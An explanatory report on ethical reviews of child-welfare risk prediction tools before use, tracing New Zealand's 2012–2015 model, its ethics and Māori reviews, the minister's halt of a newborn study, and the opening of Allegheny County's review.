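# Ethical Review of Child-Welfare Prediction Tools Before Use: What It Changed, and What That Suggests for More Capable AI

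## What child-welfare risk models do, and how they are reviewed before use

Public child-welfare agencies respond when someone suspects a parent of abusing or neglecting a child. A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses administrative records about a family to estimate the likelihood of a later event, most often the child's removal into foster care. Staff receive the estimate as a risk score and use it to help decide which families to investigate. Governments have built such models since 2012, and a brief from the US federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), recommends them to state agencies.

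A wrong score can lead an agency to investigate a family unnecessarily or to miss a child in danger. Several governments therefore asked ethicists, statisticians, lawyers or the public to examine a model before staff used it on real cases. Any organised examination of this kind is a pre-deployment review.

### From the hotline call to removal

Suppose a teacher in the United States notices that a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes, and calls the county's child-abuse hotline. State law requires many professionals to report such suspicions. In fiscal 2023, professionals made 70.9% of the reports that agencies took up, according to the federal Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025).

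A hotline worker, called a screener, then decides whether the agency will investigate the report ("screening in") or not ("screening out"). Screeners screen out a report when, for example, the caller gave too little information or the allegation falls outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. American agencies received about 4.37 million reports in fiscal 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal figures.

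If the screener accepts the teacher's report, a caseworker contacts the family within a few hours or days. The caseworker may speak with the parents, the child, and people such as the family doctor. *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), a factsheet from the federal Children's Bureau, describes two usual findings at the end of an investigation: "substantiated", meaning that the agency believes maltreatment as the law defines it took place, and "unsubstantiated". Most investigations do not end in a finding of maltreatment. In fiscal 2024, agencies found 16% of investigated children to be victims, according to the research organisation Child Trends (2026).

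Even a substantiated finding does not lead directly to removal. If the caseworker sees little further risk, the agency may close the case or refer the family to voluntary services. If the risk looks higher, a court can order the parents to accept services at home, order the child's removal, or confirm an emergency removal the agency has already made. In fiscal 2024, 167,730 American children entered foster care.

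Agencies usually use the risk score when screening allegations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the screener records the allegation, checks the names against the county's data, and then runs a tool that gives a score from 1 to 20. Under the rules the county's Department of Human Services described in 2024, the software defaults to screening in if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, and to screening out if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Investigators never see the score. The law requires an investigation of any allegation of abuse or severe neglect, whatever the score.

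The score can therefore directly affect whether anyone visits the family, but only indirectly whether a judge removes the child. The indirect effect could still be large, because removal usually follows an investigation. It also depends on how staff respond to the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored middling ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

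### How developers train a model, and on what

Developers start with past reports whose outcomes they can look up. The most detailed public account is Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). The team used 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, one for each child in each report. For each record, it compiled more than 800 variables from what county databases held on the day of the call: earlier reports, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and mental-health and drug treatment. It then looked up what happened to the child over the next two years.

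The team used probit regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to give each variable a weight and turn the weighted sum into a probability. It discarded weak predictors and kept 112 variables. It estimated the weights on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%. It then sorted the probabilities into twenty equal bands, so a score of 20 means a predicted risk in the top 5%, not a 100% chance that the outcome will occur.

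Choosing what to predict is harder. A screener wants to know whether the child will come to harm if the agency does nothing, and no database records that. Much abuse goes unreported. Official findings are a poor substitute. Child Welfare Monitor notes that recognised victims range from 1.2 per 1,000 children in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, and much of that gap comes from differences in law and practice. Deaths and near-deaths are unambiguous but too rare to model. In Allegheny, over nearly five years, only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after an earlier report.

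Developers therefore train on a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the unrecorded one. Allegheny began with two: a new report about a child screeners had screened out, and foster placement of a child they had screened in. The county later dropped the new-report model because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Placement is a more reliable sign of serious concern, but it covers only part of what screeners care about. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) notes that an agency may want to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect, and that a model trained to predict one outcome can do poorly on the two combined. Allegheny chose to predict long-term risk because it reasoned that screeners already consider the present allegation.

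Placement is also a decision by caseworkers and judges, and past decisions may have been unfair. If officials removed children from poor or Black families more readily than from other families where the danger was the same, the data will show those families as riskier and the model will reproduce the difference. Statisticians call this label bias. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) retells the standard example, which comes from healthcare. An algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs, but Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had worse access to care. An ordinary accuracy test does not detect this bias because it checks predictions against the same proxy. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains that when the errors in a proxy are not random,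 a model that predicts the proxy well may still predict the true outcome poorly.

Racial disparities can remain in a model's scores even when race is not one of its variables. In Allegheny's model without race, Black children made up 51% of the highest-risk group and 19% of the lowest. That gap could reflect real differences in danger, differences in how officials had treated families, or both. The input data can also be skewed, because a county's treatment records omit families who pay privately for drug treatment. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes their audit of a national model in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children on 280 variables. The audit found that the model worked in practice as a detector of poverty. A high score can also raise a family's next score, because it prompts an investigation that adds to the family's file. *Predictive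 risk decision-making tools in child welfare* (Keddell, 2026) lists such feedback loops among the critics' main objections.

A subtler distortion arises because the agency's own response affects the outcome. Suppose a family gets help after an investigation and so keeps its child. The records show no removal, so a naive model gives the next similar family a low score, and the screener does not open the investigation that would have helped. Zhang and Coston (2026) formalize this problem in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* Let *X* be the recorded facts about a child, *Y* the recorded outcome, and *Y*(0) the outcome if the agency screens the report out. The screener needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention. A model trained on all past records instead estimates E[*Y* | *X*], which averages over both investigated and screened-out reports.

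The simplest fix is to train only on children who were screened out. This works if *X* includes everything that influenced both the screening decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case had some chance of being screened out. The first assumption is hard to accept at a hotline, because the screener heard the current allegation and Allegheny's score does not reflect it. Allegheny's placement model also used children who had been screened in, so it estimates the chance of removal given an investigation, not the danger to a child whose case is screened out. Developers can easily miss the problem. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write code for such predictions without guidance. In the child-welfare task, the first six models they tested never addressed the problem, and the five newer ones addressed it in 23% of responses.

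Some evidence suggests that Allegheny's scores reflect more than the agency's habits. The model's developers linked the reports to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Among children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had come to the hospital with injuries from a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who never scored above 1. The gap for accidental falls was small, at 5.25% compared with 3.79%. Hospital staff also report suspected abuse, so the two sets of records are not wholly independent, but a model that predicted only the agency's habits would be unlikely to produce such different gaps for assaults and falls.

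### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A score leads to action only when the agency sets a threshold and treats reports above it differently. Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports, each about one child, and 100 of those children enter foster care within two years, a base rate of 10%. The county flags the reports with the highest scores for investigation. The middle row of the table uses the hit rate of Allegheny's first model, in which the top 25% of scores included 58% of the children later placed. The other rows are plausible guesses for a model of similar quality.

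| Share flagged | Flagged, child enters care | Flagged, child does not (false positives) | Not flagged, child enters care (false negatives) | Not flagged, child does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 33 | 67 | 67 | 833 |
| Top 25% | 58 | 192 | 42 | 708 |
| Top 50% | 82 | 418 | 18 | 482 |

At the middle threshold the county flags 250 families, and no removal follows for 192 of them. Lowering the threshold to flag half of all reports finds 24 more of the children who enter care but adds 226 false positives, about nine for each additional child found. Raising it instead to flag only the top 10% avoids 125 false positives but misses 25 more children. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and statistics cannot determine how many needless investigations are justified to avoid missing one child. Allegheny's leaders gave the most weight to deaths and near-deaths and set their threshold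 for mandatory screen-in to include as many of those cases as possible, which came to 49%.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the model. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 children enter care, and the model catches the same proportion of them and wrongly flags the same proportion of the rest. The county would flag about 220 families, and about 12 of them would have a child removed. Roughly one flag in 19 would be correct, instead of one in four.

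These are errors in predicting the proxy, so a false positive may be a family in which the child was in real danger and the investigation brought help in time. Some correct predictions may be of removals that should never have happened. Screeners without a model also make errors, so it isn't fair to compare the model with a perfect forecast. The Allegheny developers compared their model with a simple rule that flags any report involving someone who had at least two reports in the past year. The rule flagged 21% of reports, and 15% of those children entered care within two years. Among the same number of reports with the highest model scores, 27% did.

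Reviewers often see a single summary figure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later entered care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking. Allegheny's placement model, in the version that did not use race as a predictor, reached 76%. The number of families an agency will wrongly flag also depends on the score at which it flags them and on the share of children who enter care, so a reviewer cannot calculate that number from the AUC alone.

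### Forms of review, and who can refuse

Five kinds of pre-deployment review recur. They differ in what they examine and, more importantly, in who has the power to stop the model.

| Form | Main question | Who usually commissions it | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Is using the model morally acceptable, and on what conditions? | The agency that wants the model | The agency or its minister; the reviewers advise |
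| Research-ethics committee | Does a study treat its subjects acceptably? | The researchers, who must apply | The committee, but only over research |
| Privacy or impact assessment | What harms does the agency expect, and how will it limit them? | The agency, often under a law or policy | The agency; in some countries also a regulator |
| Performance trial | Does the model rank cases well, and do decisions improve? | The agency or a research funder | The agency |
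| Community consultation | What do the people affected think of the plan? | The agency | The agency or elected officials |

Only the research-ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) usually has the power to stop the work it reviews. That power covers the study and generally ends when the agency adopts the model as part of its ordinary service. An ethics review considers a wider range of issues, but its findings are not binding. Allegheny County, for example, commissioned an ethics review of its model and decided how to respond to it.

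Among the forms of review, performance trials vary most in strength. The easiest is to run the model on past records. A "silent" trial computes scores on live cases without showing them to staff, so it tests the predictions but not how people react to them. A field experiment such as *Better Together?* (2025) compares child-protection work with and without an algorithm's support, so it can detect effects on decisions. Many evaluations of these effects happen only after launch. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that in Allegheny, the ethical analysis came before the tool was used and the independent impact evaluation came after.

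All five can do less once an agency has chosen a supplier and signed a contract. By then the agency has money and reputation at stake, and its reviewers tend to discuss how to use a model rather than whether to have one. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critical reading of Allegheny's official documents, titles its account of the case "Foreclosure at Procurement".

### Judging whether a review changed anything

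A review may stop a tool, alter its design, set conditions on its use, delay it, or change nothing. The final report is not enough to establish which of these happened, because agencies tend to present safeguards as results of consultation. A change therefore counts as an effect of the review only if the record shows that it was not already planned. For example, if reviewers recommend hiding scores from investigators, but a specification written a year earlier already hid them, the review endorsed that decision but did not cause it. The best evidence is a dated record of the original plan, the criticism, the agency's reply and the changed plan.

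The test will miss some effects. Developers who expect an ethicist's questions may drop a doubtful variable in advance, and a reviewer may change an official's mind in a conversation that nobody writes down. A refusal can also have several causes, such as an election, a budget cut or a newspaper story. A critical review on file therefore does not prove that the review was decisive.

The public record covers a skewed sample of tools. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) puts the number of states using them at 11. Only a handful of American tools are publicly documented in detail. Some agencies, like Allegheny's, publish because they are proud of their process.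 Other tools become public because journalists, auditors or litigants pursued a controversy. The national audit that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe reached its client in March 2020 and was never released. They could report its findings only six years later, without naming the country.

The documented cases are especially likely to leave out models that an agency quietly dropped after an internal objection, which makes reviews look weaker than they are. They are also especially likely to leave out models that went into use without review, which makes review look more common than it is. The documented cases can show how a review came to influence a decision or failed to, but counting them doesn't give a reliable success rate.

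## New Zealand, 2012 to 2015: favourable ethics reviews and a minister's refusal

In 2012 New Zealand's government proposed an automated score that would alert professionals to young children at risk of maltreatment, in some cases before anyone had reported a concern. Its officials searched the literature and found no country that had done this. The Ministry of Social Development ran the welfare-benefit system and the national child-protection agency, Child, Youth and Family, so it already held much of the data. Over the next two years it commissioned two ethics reviews, sent both to outside experts and prepared a privacy assessment. In November 2014 a new minister stopped the first planned test on living children.

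### A score for children in families on benefits

The government wanted to spend money early on the families likely to need the most help later, a policy it called social investment. *Not on My Watch!*, Ballantyne's 2021 thesis on the case, links the scoring plan to that policy. A University of Auckland team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built the first model in 2012 at the ministry's request.

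The team used records of 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had started a period on a benefit before the child turned two. These children were about a third of all those born in that period. The team began with 224 variables and kept 132, according to *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case that draws on interviews with the minister and the ministry's chief executive. Most of the variables described the caregiver and the caregiver's partner, including their time on unemployment benefit and any criminal record. The model produced a new score whenever the family's benefit changed, for example because a partner had left, so a child's score could rise or fall over time.

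The proxy outcome was a substantiated finding of abuse or neglect by age five. About one child in eight in the data had such a finding. The share was 48% among the tenth of children with the highest scores, 29% in the next tenth, and about 2% in the lowest tenth. The AUC was about 76%, the same as for Allegheny's placement model.

Of every 100 children in the top tenth, 52 had no finding by their fifth birthday. If the agency had acted on the scores, it would have approached the families of all 100. Some of the 52 may have come to harm that nobody recorded. By age seven, slightly more than half of the group had a finding.

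The developers suggested offering intensive help to the top two tenths, about 5% of all the country's children. In that group, 37% had a finding of maltreatment. The developers estimated that each case prevented would cost $48,000, assuming that help would cost $8,210 a family and prevent 46% of the cases that would otherwise occur. Helping a family would then prevent an average of about 0.17 cases (0.37 × 0.46), and $8,210 divided by 0.17 is roughly $48,000. The 46% came from an American home-visiting programme, the Nurse Family Partnership. Researchers could test its effect on substantiated maltreatment at only one of three sites.

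Ministry analysts then built a second model that could score 94% of newborns, whether or not their families received benefits. *Predictive Modeling*, the abstract of their study, explains that they developed the model on children born in 2010 and tested it on children born in 2007. Of the 5% of children with the highest scores, about 31% had a substantiated finding by age five, and 57% had been the subject of at least one report. Measured by substantiated findings, about 69% of this group were therefore false positives.

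### Dare's conditional approval

The developers said in their 2012 report that the model needed a full ethical evaluation before anyone used it. The ministry asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland who later also reviewed Allegheny County's tool, to do the evaluation. In *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, Dare (2013) weighed the competing moral claims without giving any automatic priority. He argued that rights alone could not settle the question because they conflict, as when a parent's right to privacy stands in the way of a child's right to protection.

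Dare's main argument compares the model with existing practice. Social workers already have to predict harm, and they sometimes miss children in danger or intrude on parents who would never hurt a child. Dare therefore asked whether the model would make these problems better or worse, and judged the alternative ways of identifying families "no better and quite probably worse". The argument is stronger for families already under assessment than for families nobody had reported. Existing practice left many unreported families alone, so a wrong score would add an intrusion without replacing a worse judgement.

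Dare also assessed the model against ten conditions that a programme should meet before it screens apparently healthy people for disease. For example, the disease must be important, the test must be acceptable to the public, and a treatment must exist. Wilson and Jungner proposed the conditions in 1968, and the World Health Organization published them. Other researchers had already adapted them to predictive models. Dare found the model "largely compliant", but he used prostate-cancer screening to show that a programme can meet the conditions and still do more harm than good.

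The child-maltreatment model had a smaller share of false positives and a higher AUC than the blood test for prostate cancer that spread widely in the early 1990s. About 75% of men whose blood test result was high enough to justify a biopsy did not have cancer, and the test's AUC was 67%. Many of the biopsies and treatments caused serious harm. Dare argued that an offer of family support would do far less damage than a biopsy. It might even help a wrongly flagged family. But a biopsy can establish whether a man has cancer now, while no examination can establish whether a parent will mistreat a child in three years' time. Any later finding of maltreatment is also a social worker's judgement.

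Dare had the most difficulty with the condition that a treatment must exist. He reviewed six programmes and found weaknesses in the evidence for each. The New Zealand one, a home-visiting scheme called Early Start, reduced parents' own reports of harsh punishment, but contacts recorded by Child, Youth and Family did not differ between families who had the visits and those who did not. Dare argued that a programme need not cure the problem as long as its benefits, including better parenting and a better home environment, outweigh the burdens of screening. By that standard, he thought the model met the condition. This is the weakest part of his approval, because a risk score cannot protect a child unless some service works.

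Dare made 17 recommendations. The most important was that families should be free to refuse help. He noted that people compelled to accept services tend to resist them, and that compulsion can drive a family into hiding. He also considered a legal argument for compulsion, that a 48% risk looks close to the "balance of probabilities" a civil court requires before it acts against someone. But the court applies that standard to a wrong that someone has already committed, after a hearing in which the person can answer the claim, whereas a family with a high score has done nothing it needs to answer for.

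He recommended that only senior, experienced and specially trained staff see the scores, under a specific duty of confidentiality. Help should be supportive and never punitive, and staff should learn that most flagged families would not go on to mistreat a child. Professionals should keep their existing ways of referring children, and the score should not replace their judgement. He disagreed with the developers on one point, the fixed cut-off at the top two tenths, which he considered arbitrary.

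Dare concluded that using the model would be ethically justified if the ministry addressed these recommendations. He said that he had not checked the developers' claims about accuracy or made a legal assessment. It was reasonable for a philosopher to leave the statistics to others, but the comparisons with social workers and with cancer tests both rely on the accuracy figures, so his approval also depended on those figures being right.

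### Māori issues, peer reviews and privacy

Dare also told the ministry that he had neither the expertise nor the standing to assess what the model would mean for Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people. The ministry commissioned a separate review. *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling* (Blank, Cram and colleagues, 2013) reported that 61% of children with a substantiated finding by age five were Māori. The benefits and harms of scoring would therefore mainly affect Māori families. In the second model, Māori children made up 69% of the 3,000 with the highest scores, somewhat more than their share of recorded findings.

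The reviewers used Te Ara Tika, guidelines for Māori research ethics with three levels: minimum standard, good practice and best practice. They ruled out best practice because it requires Māori control, and a government department would run the tool. They warned of "hyper-vigilance", in which professionals would visit high-scoring families more often and so might find more to record, whether or not the children were in greater danger. They also expected roughly 2,000 Māori newborns a year to receive high scores. Serving their families could take up the whole Māori workforce for preventive services and leave nobody for other families.

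Blank and colleagues asked the ministry to find out which services Māori families lacked and then to consult widely with Māori, including iwi (tribes). They thought the plan was too vague in 2013 for useful consultation, but that officials might be reluctant to change the details once they had worked them out.

The review recommended that Māori themselves decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and did not itself approve the model. Yet *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, a Ministry of Social Development web page about the reviews, presents Dare's conclusion, that the ethical concerns can be reduced or are plausibly outweighed by the benefits, as the single conclusion of the whole set of studies.

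Some of the reviewers were also not independent of the model. Vaithianathan and her colleague Irene de Haan, who had both worked on it, wrote the Māori review with Dare and three others. The ministry did send the work to outsiders. The Social Investment Agency's *Predictive Modelling* lists three peer reviews of Dare's report, by Archard, Oakley and Downie, and two of the Māori review, by Pitama and by Cindy Blackstock of a Canadian First Nations children's organisation. Schwartz, Kempe, Baxter and the national statistics office reviewed the study of the second model, and the ministry asked for a Māori epidemiologist's appraisal as part of Baxter (2013). Outsiders therefore examined accuracy as well as ethics, but in separate documents.

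The ministry's own analysts wrote the privacy impact assessment, which covered the research programme but not routine use of scores. They discussed it with the Privacy Commissioner's office and two ethics committees, one of which was the National Ethics Advisory Committee (NEAC). NEAC's *Sharing Identifiable Health Information for Use in Predictive Risk Modelling Research* reports that the Minister of Health had asked the committee whether the ministry could properly receive identifiable health records for the research. On NEAC's recommendation, the ministry arranged for other approved researchers to use the study data through the statistics office.

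### Keddell's critique and the developers' reply

Emily Keddell, a social-work scholar at the University of Otago, criticised the model in comments quoted at length in *Is big data really able to predict child abuse?* (Campbell, 2015). She accepted that it might well identify parents who needed support. But she saw those parents as the product of an unequal society, and thought that an individual service for a flagged family would draw attention away from policy. She thought it would also suggest that some people have an innate tendency to abuse children, which will emerge unless the state finds them first. She proposed asking instead how to reduce the known causes of abuse, through measures such as reducing poverty, making drug treatment easier to access and giving better support to people leaving state care.

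Dare had considered a version of this objection in 2013. He pointed out that New Zealand already offered every family a light programme of nurse visits, and it had not solved the problem. A programme intensive enough to prevent maltreatment would be very expensive to offer to everyone, would spend most of its money on families who did not need it, and would impose close attention on every family. He recommended keeping the universal services and adding targeted ones. His argument is a better reply to a proposal for universal parenting services than to Keddell, who also wanted poverty reduced.

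Blank and colleagues made a more statistical argument against simply targeting poor families. The strongest predictors in the second model were an older sibling's contact with child protection, a parent's own contact as a child, and time on benefits. Only time on benefits measures poverty directly, so they doubted that poverty alone would separate high-risk families from the rest. Their point about prediction is fair, but it strengthens another objection, because two of the three predictors record the agency's own past attention to the family. A social-work academic whom Campbell interviewed but did not name said that contact with the agency "predicts itself".

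Vaithianathan defended the model in the Centre for Public Impact's *How data analytics can help protect vulnerable children*, saying that social workers cannot search thousands of linked records by hand and may pick up only fragments of a family's history. In a conference summary, she accepted that the model could not replace a fuller clinical assessment. In 2015 she said that delay was frustrating because the risks to a child accumulate and early help can limit them.

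The dispute is partly about what the state would do with a high score. A false positive would do little direct harm if the family were offered generous help that it could refuse, though Keddell's concern about stigma would remain. The harm could be severe if a social worker treated the score as a reason to remove a child. Campbell doubted that a caseworker would dare to leave a child at home with a high score on file, since the score would count against the caseworker if something went wrong. In her 2026 encyclopedia entry, Keddell still lists the targeting of disadvantaged families among the main criticisms and adds that such scores are not necessarily more accurate than human judgement.

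### The newborn study and the minister's order

By November 2014 the ministry wanted to test the second model on children whose outcomes were not yet known. It proposed to score all 60,000 or so babies born in 2015, link their records every week or fortnight, and check after two years how many of those with high scores had come to the authorities' attention. It would also ask some district health boards, which already had their own ways of identifying families in need, for lists of infants who might be offered intensive help. Researchers would compare those lists with the model's.

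The ministry attached two scientific reviews to its application to a health and disability ethics committee, having commissioned them to give the committee different views. McLean reported on them in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* after the government released the documents. Nevil Pierse, a public-health statistician at the University of Otago, wanted the project stopped. He argued that slightly better prediction was of little value when the main causes of abuse were poverty and its effects, and that the work was largely an "excuse for inaction". He also argued that the data were poor and much abuse went undetected, so the model would at best confirm what the agency already believed. Even among the 1% of children at highest risk, he said, most would probably not suffer abuse. He praised the study's scientific design but regretted that so much effort had gone into it.

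Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work at the University of Melbourne, found the plan "very compelling". He thought governments would use such data in any case and researchers should work out how to do it well. He also thought a score could reduce individual workers' bias and help an agency with scarce resources. But he warned that prediction would be useless without effective services, and that successful targeting could lead governments to cut services for everyone else. He advised testing each type of maltreatment separately, since neglect and sexual abuse may have different causes. The developers had tried separate models in 2012 and found no significant gain.

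Pierse and Shlonsky disagreed more about the purpose of prediction than about the statistics. Pierse judged the study by whether it would reduce abuse, and thought it would not. Shlonsky thought it could help an agency that had to choose among families.

The ministry asked the committee to hear the application in secret, citing a part of the Official Information Act that protects confidential advice from ministers and officials. Anne Tolley had just replaced Paula Bennett, who had supported the model, as Minister for Social Development. In a briefing paper, the ministry asked Tolley only to note the work's progress. She wrote on the paper "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" and ordered the work to stop immediately. On her direction, the ministry withdrew the application shortly after lodging it, before the committee had ruled. The public learned of this only in July 2015,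 eight months later.

Tolley understood the study to mean that officials would withhold services from children they knew to be at risk. Dare replied in a newspaper article that the study would not have changed the services the children received. The ministry likewise said that social workers and police would have continued to respond to every report.

Dare was right that no child would have lost a service, but the minister's objection does not depend entirely on her misreading. RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) reports that the briefing paper acknowledged that information about a child at very high risk might sit in the system without anyone requesting it or acting on it. The ministry's application to the committee listed the same problem. Even if the child were no worse off than before, the state would have held a warning and failed to act on it.

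Even Vaithianathan opposed the design. She expected some of the children with high scores to die or suffer serious harm during the two years, and asked how officials would then explain that they had known of the risk since birth. She also doubted that anyone would learn more from the study than they already had from past records. The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, believed no ethics committee in the country would have accepted a plan not to intervene.

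The study was in effect a silent trial. There was a scientific reason to keep the scores from staff, because any successful help the scores prompted would have made the model look less accurate than it was. Susan Morton, who led a study that had followed 7,000 New Zealand children since before birth, told RNZ that her team had a procedure for connecting families with services if they seemed to be at risk. A similar procedure would have made the newborn study easier to defend, although its results would have been harder to interpret.

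Dare's 2013 review gave little support to this design, because the ministry now proposed to produce the scores without offering families intensive help. He had assessed a programme that would offer such help to families with high scores, and his first recommendation was to make that offer.

In interviews in 2021, Tolley gave Bukowitz and O'Loughlin broader reasons. She thought officials and academics had designed the tool centrally with little idea of how it would work in practice. She asked what an official was supposed to say at the door of a family a model had flagged for violence. She said she could already name the ten families in her own electorate who most concerned the ministry, and that solutions usually came from the community. She also doubted that the government had a "social licence", meaning enough public acceptance to use the tool legitimately, and was unsure it had gained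 one even by the time her party left office in 2017.

These recollections date from seven years later, and her 2014 note was about the study, but they are consistent with a weakness in the preparation. The ministry had presented its work to expert forums and a Māori reference group, but the wide consultation that Blank and colleagues recommended had not happened. Public acceptance was one of the screening conditions, so Dare had expected some continuing public concern and hoped that his recommendations answered it. Brendan Boyle, then the ministry's chief executive, later said that officials should have engaged people earlier, though with a plan developed enough to discuss. He also thought they should have helped the minister understand the work better before asking for her support.

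### What happened to the model

Tolley did allow a smaller test. The ministry planned to give about 20 old, anonymised cases to two groups of the social workers who assess new reports. One group would receive the risk score and training in how to use it, and the other would see only the case information. Researchers would compare both groups' decisions with those an expert panel considered best. The ministry budgeted up to $100,000 and expected to finish in early 2016. The test could show whether the score improved decisions on past cases, but not whether using it would make children safer.

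The proposed use had also narrowed. The original plan was to score children in advance and alert professionals to those with high scores. In December 2014 the ministry told Tolley that if it ever used the model at its contact centre, it would keep no standing list of children. Under the new "ask and answer" design, the system would combine a child's records only after someone had reported a concern and a social worker had requested the information. Families nobody had reported would have no score, which removed the most contentious part of the plan but also meant that the model could not identify a child before the first report.

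Bukowitz and O'Loughlin conclude that the political reaction ended New Zealand's use of the algorithm. The government turned instead to teams of officials from several ministries who shared information about families. By 2026 the use of such tools was under discussion again. Information for Practice's *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* (2026) lists a March article from The Conversation on the opportunities and dangers of using them more actively. The pressure on workers shows in the number of reports of concern, which rose 44% to more than 108,000 in the year to June 2025, according to *Independent Children’s Monitor review progress on Dame Poutasi recommendations*, a statement from Oranga Tamariki, the agency that now handles child protection.

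### Which changes the reviews caused

Much of the evidence on this point comes from Dare's own footnotes, which cite proposals the developers and the government had already made in 2012.

| Feature or change | What the dated record shows | Did a review cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help for flagged families | The developers already preferred it in 2012 | No; Dare gave fuller reasons for it |
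| Scoring nearly all births | The government was already considering it in 2012 | No |
| Keeping referrals by professionals | The government proposed this in 2012 | No |
| Scores for senior staff only | Dare recommended it in 2013, but no live system followed | It never took effect |
| Study data open to other researchers | NEAC recommended it and the ministry arranged it | Yes |
| End of the newborn study | Tolley ordered it in November 2014 | No sign that one did |
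| Scoring only on request | The ministry proposed it a month after her order | Possibly in part; her order is the likelier cause |

Pierse asked the ministry to stop and it did, so he is the one reviewer who might seem to have succeeded. McLean's account of the released documents shows that he and Tolley agreed on the result, but not that he persuaded her. He objected to poor data and to the neglect of poverty, while she objected to watching children without acting.

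The move to scoring on request is harder to judge. It fits Dare's advice to share the information as narrowly as possible, and the November application already included some work on how scores might help with reported children. But the ministry gave up the standing list more than a year after receiving Dare's advice, and only after the minister had intervened.

The reviews may have had a larger effect by delaying the trial. In October 2012 the government announced that it would develop and trial a model, and Bennett was in favour. By the time the ministry had a trial ready, there had been an election and Tolley had replaced Bennett as minister. The reviews account for only part of those two years, because analysts were also building and testing the second model. But if the ministry had skipped the reviews, it might have put its plan to Bennett.

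## Allegheny County: the ethics review of the call-screening tool

In the autumn of 2014, while New Zealand's ministry was preparing its newborn study, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave Rhema Vaithianathan's team a contract to help it make better use of records it already linked across its jail, welfare, health and child-protection systems. The county chose her team from 15 bidders, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). In mid-2015 the county and the researchers decided to score a family when someone called the hotline about a child, rather than at every birth. The county began using the resulting Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016.

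Two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, reviewed the ethics of the plan. Dare had reviewed the New Zealand model, and Gambrill was a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley. They approved the tool subject to recommendations. They also went further than Dare had in 2013, arguing that it would be ethically troubling not to use the most accurate prediction available.

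### The design at launch

The tool scored every child in the household, not just the alleged victim, because hotline staff told the developers that the choice of which child to record as the victim was somewhat arbitrary. It drew on records about the parents, the alleged abuser and other people connected with the call, including how long a parent had received welfare payments. It also used the poverty rate in the family's ZIP code.

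Each child received one score for the risk of foster placement and another for the risk of a new report. The screener saw only the highest of all the scores in a family. If the highest placement score was 12 and the highest new-report score was 16, the screen showed 16.

Only the placement score could trigger the default. At 18 or above, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). A supervisor could still decide against an investigation but had to document the reason. Below 18, the screen showed a high, medium or low category and set no default. In early 2017 about one report in ten had no score, because the county knew little about the people involved beyond details such as age and address.

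### When the reviewers wrote

The published review is dated April 2017, eight months after the launch, but the reviewers almost certainly finished it between late March and August 2016, as the county maintains. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) cite a paper by the developers dated 23 March 2016. They also describe as current practice a rule that the county changed when it launched the tool. The county's reply describes staff training as complete and looks ahead to the "early weeks" of use.

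By then the county had made the larger decisions. It had signed the contract about eighteen months earlier, settled on scoring at the hotline in mid-2015, and invited bids for outside evaluations in December 2015. The reviewers could still influence who saw the scores and what staff learned about the scores, but they were poorly placed to persuade the county not to build a model.

### The argument for using the tool

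Dare and Gambrill begin, as Dare had in New Zealand, by comparing a model's errors with those staff already make. They assert that predictive models make fewer errors than either checklists filled in by hand or very good professionals relying on experience. A model's errors are also easier to measure, so staff can allow for them.

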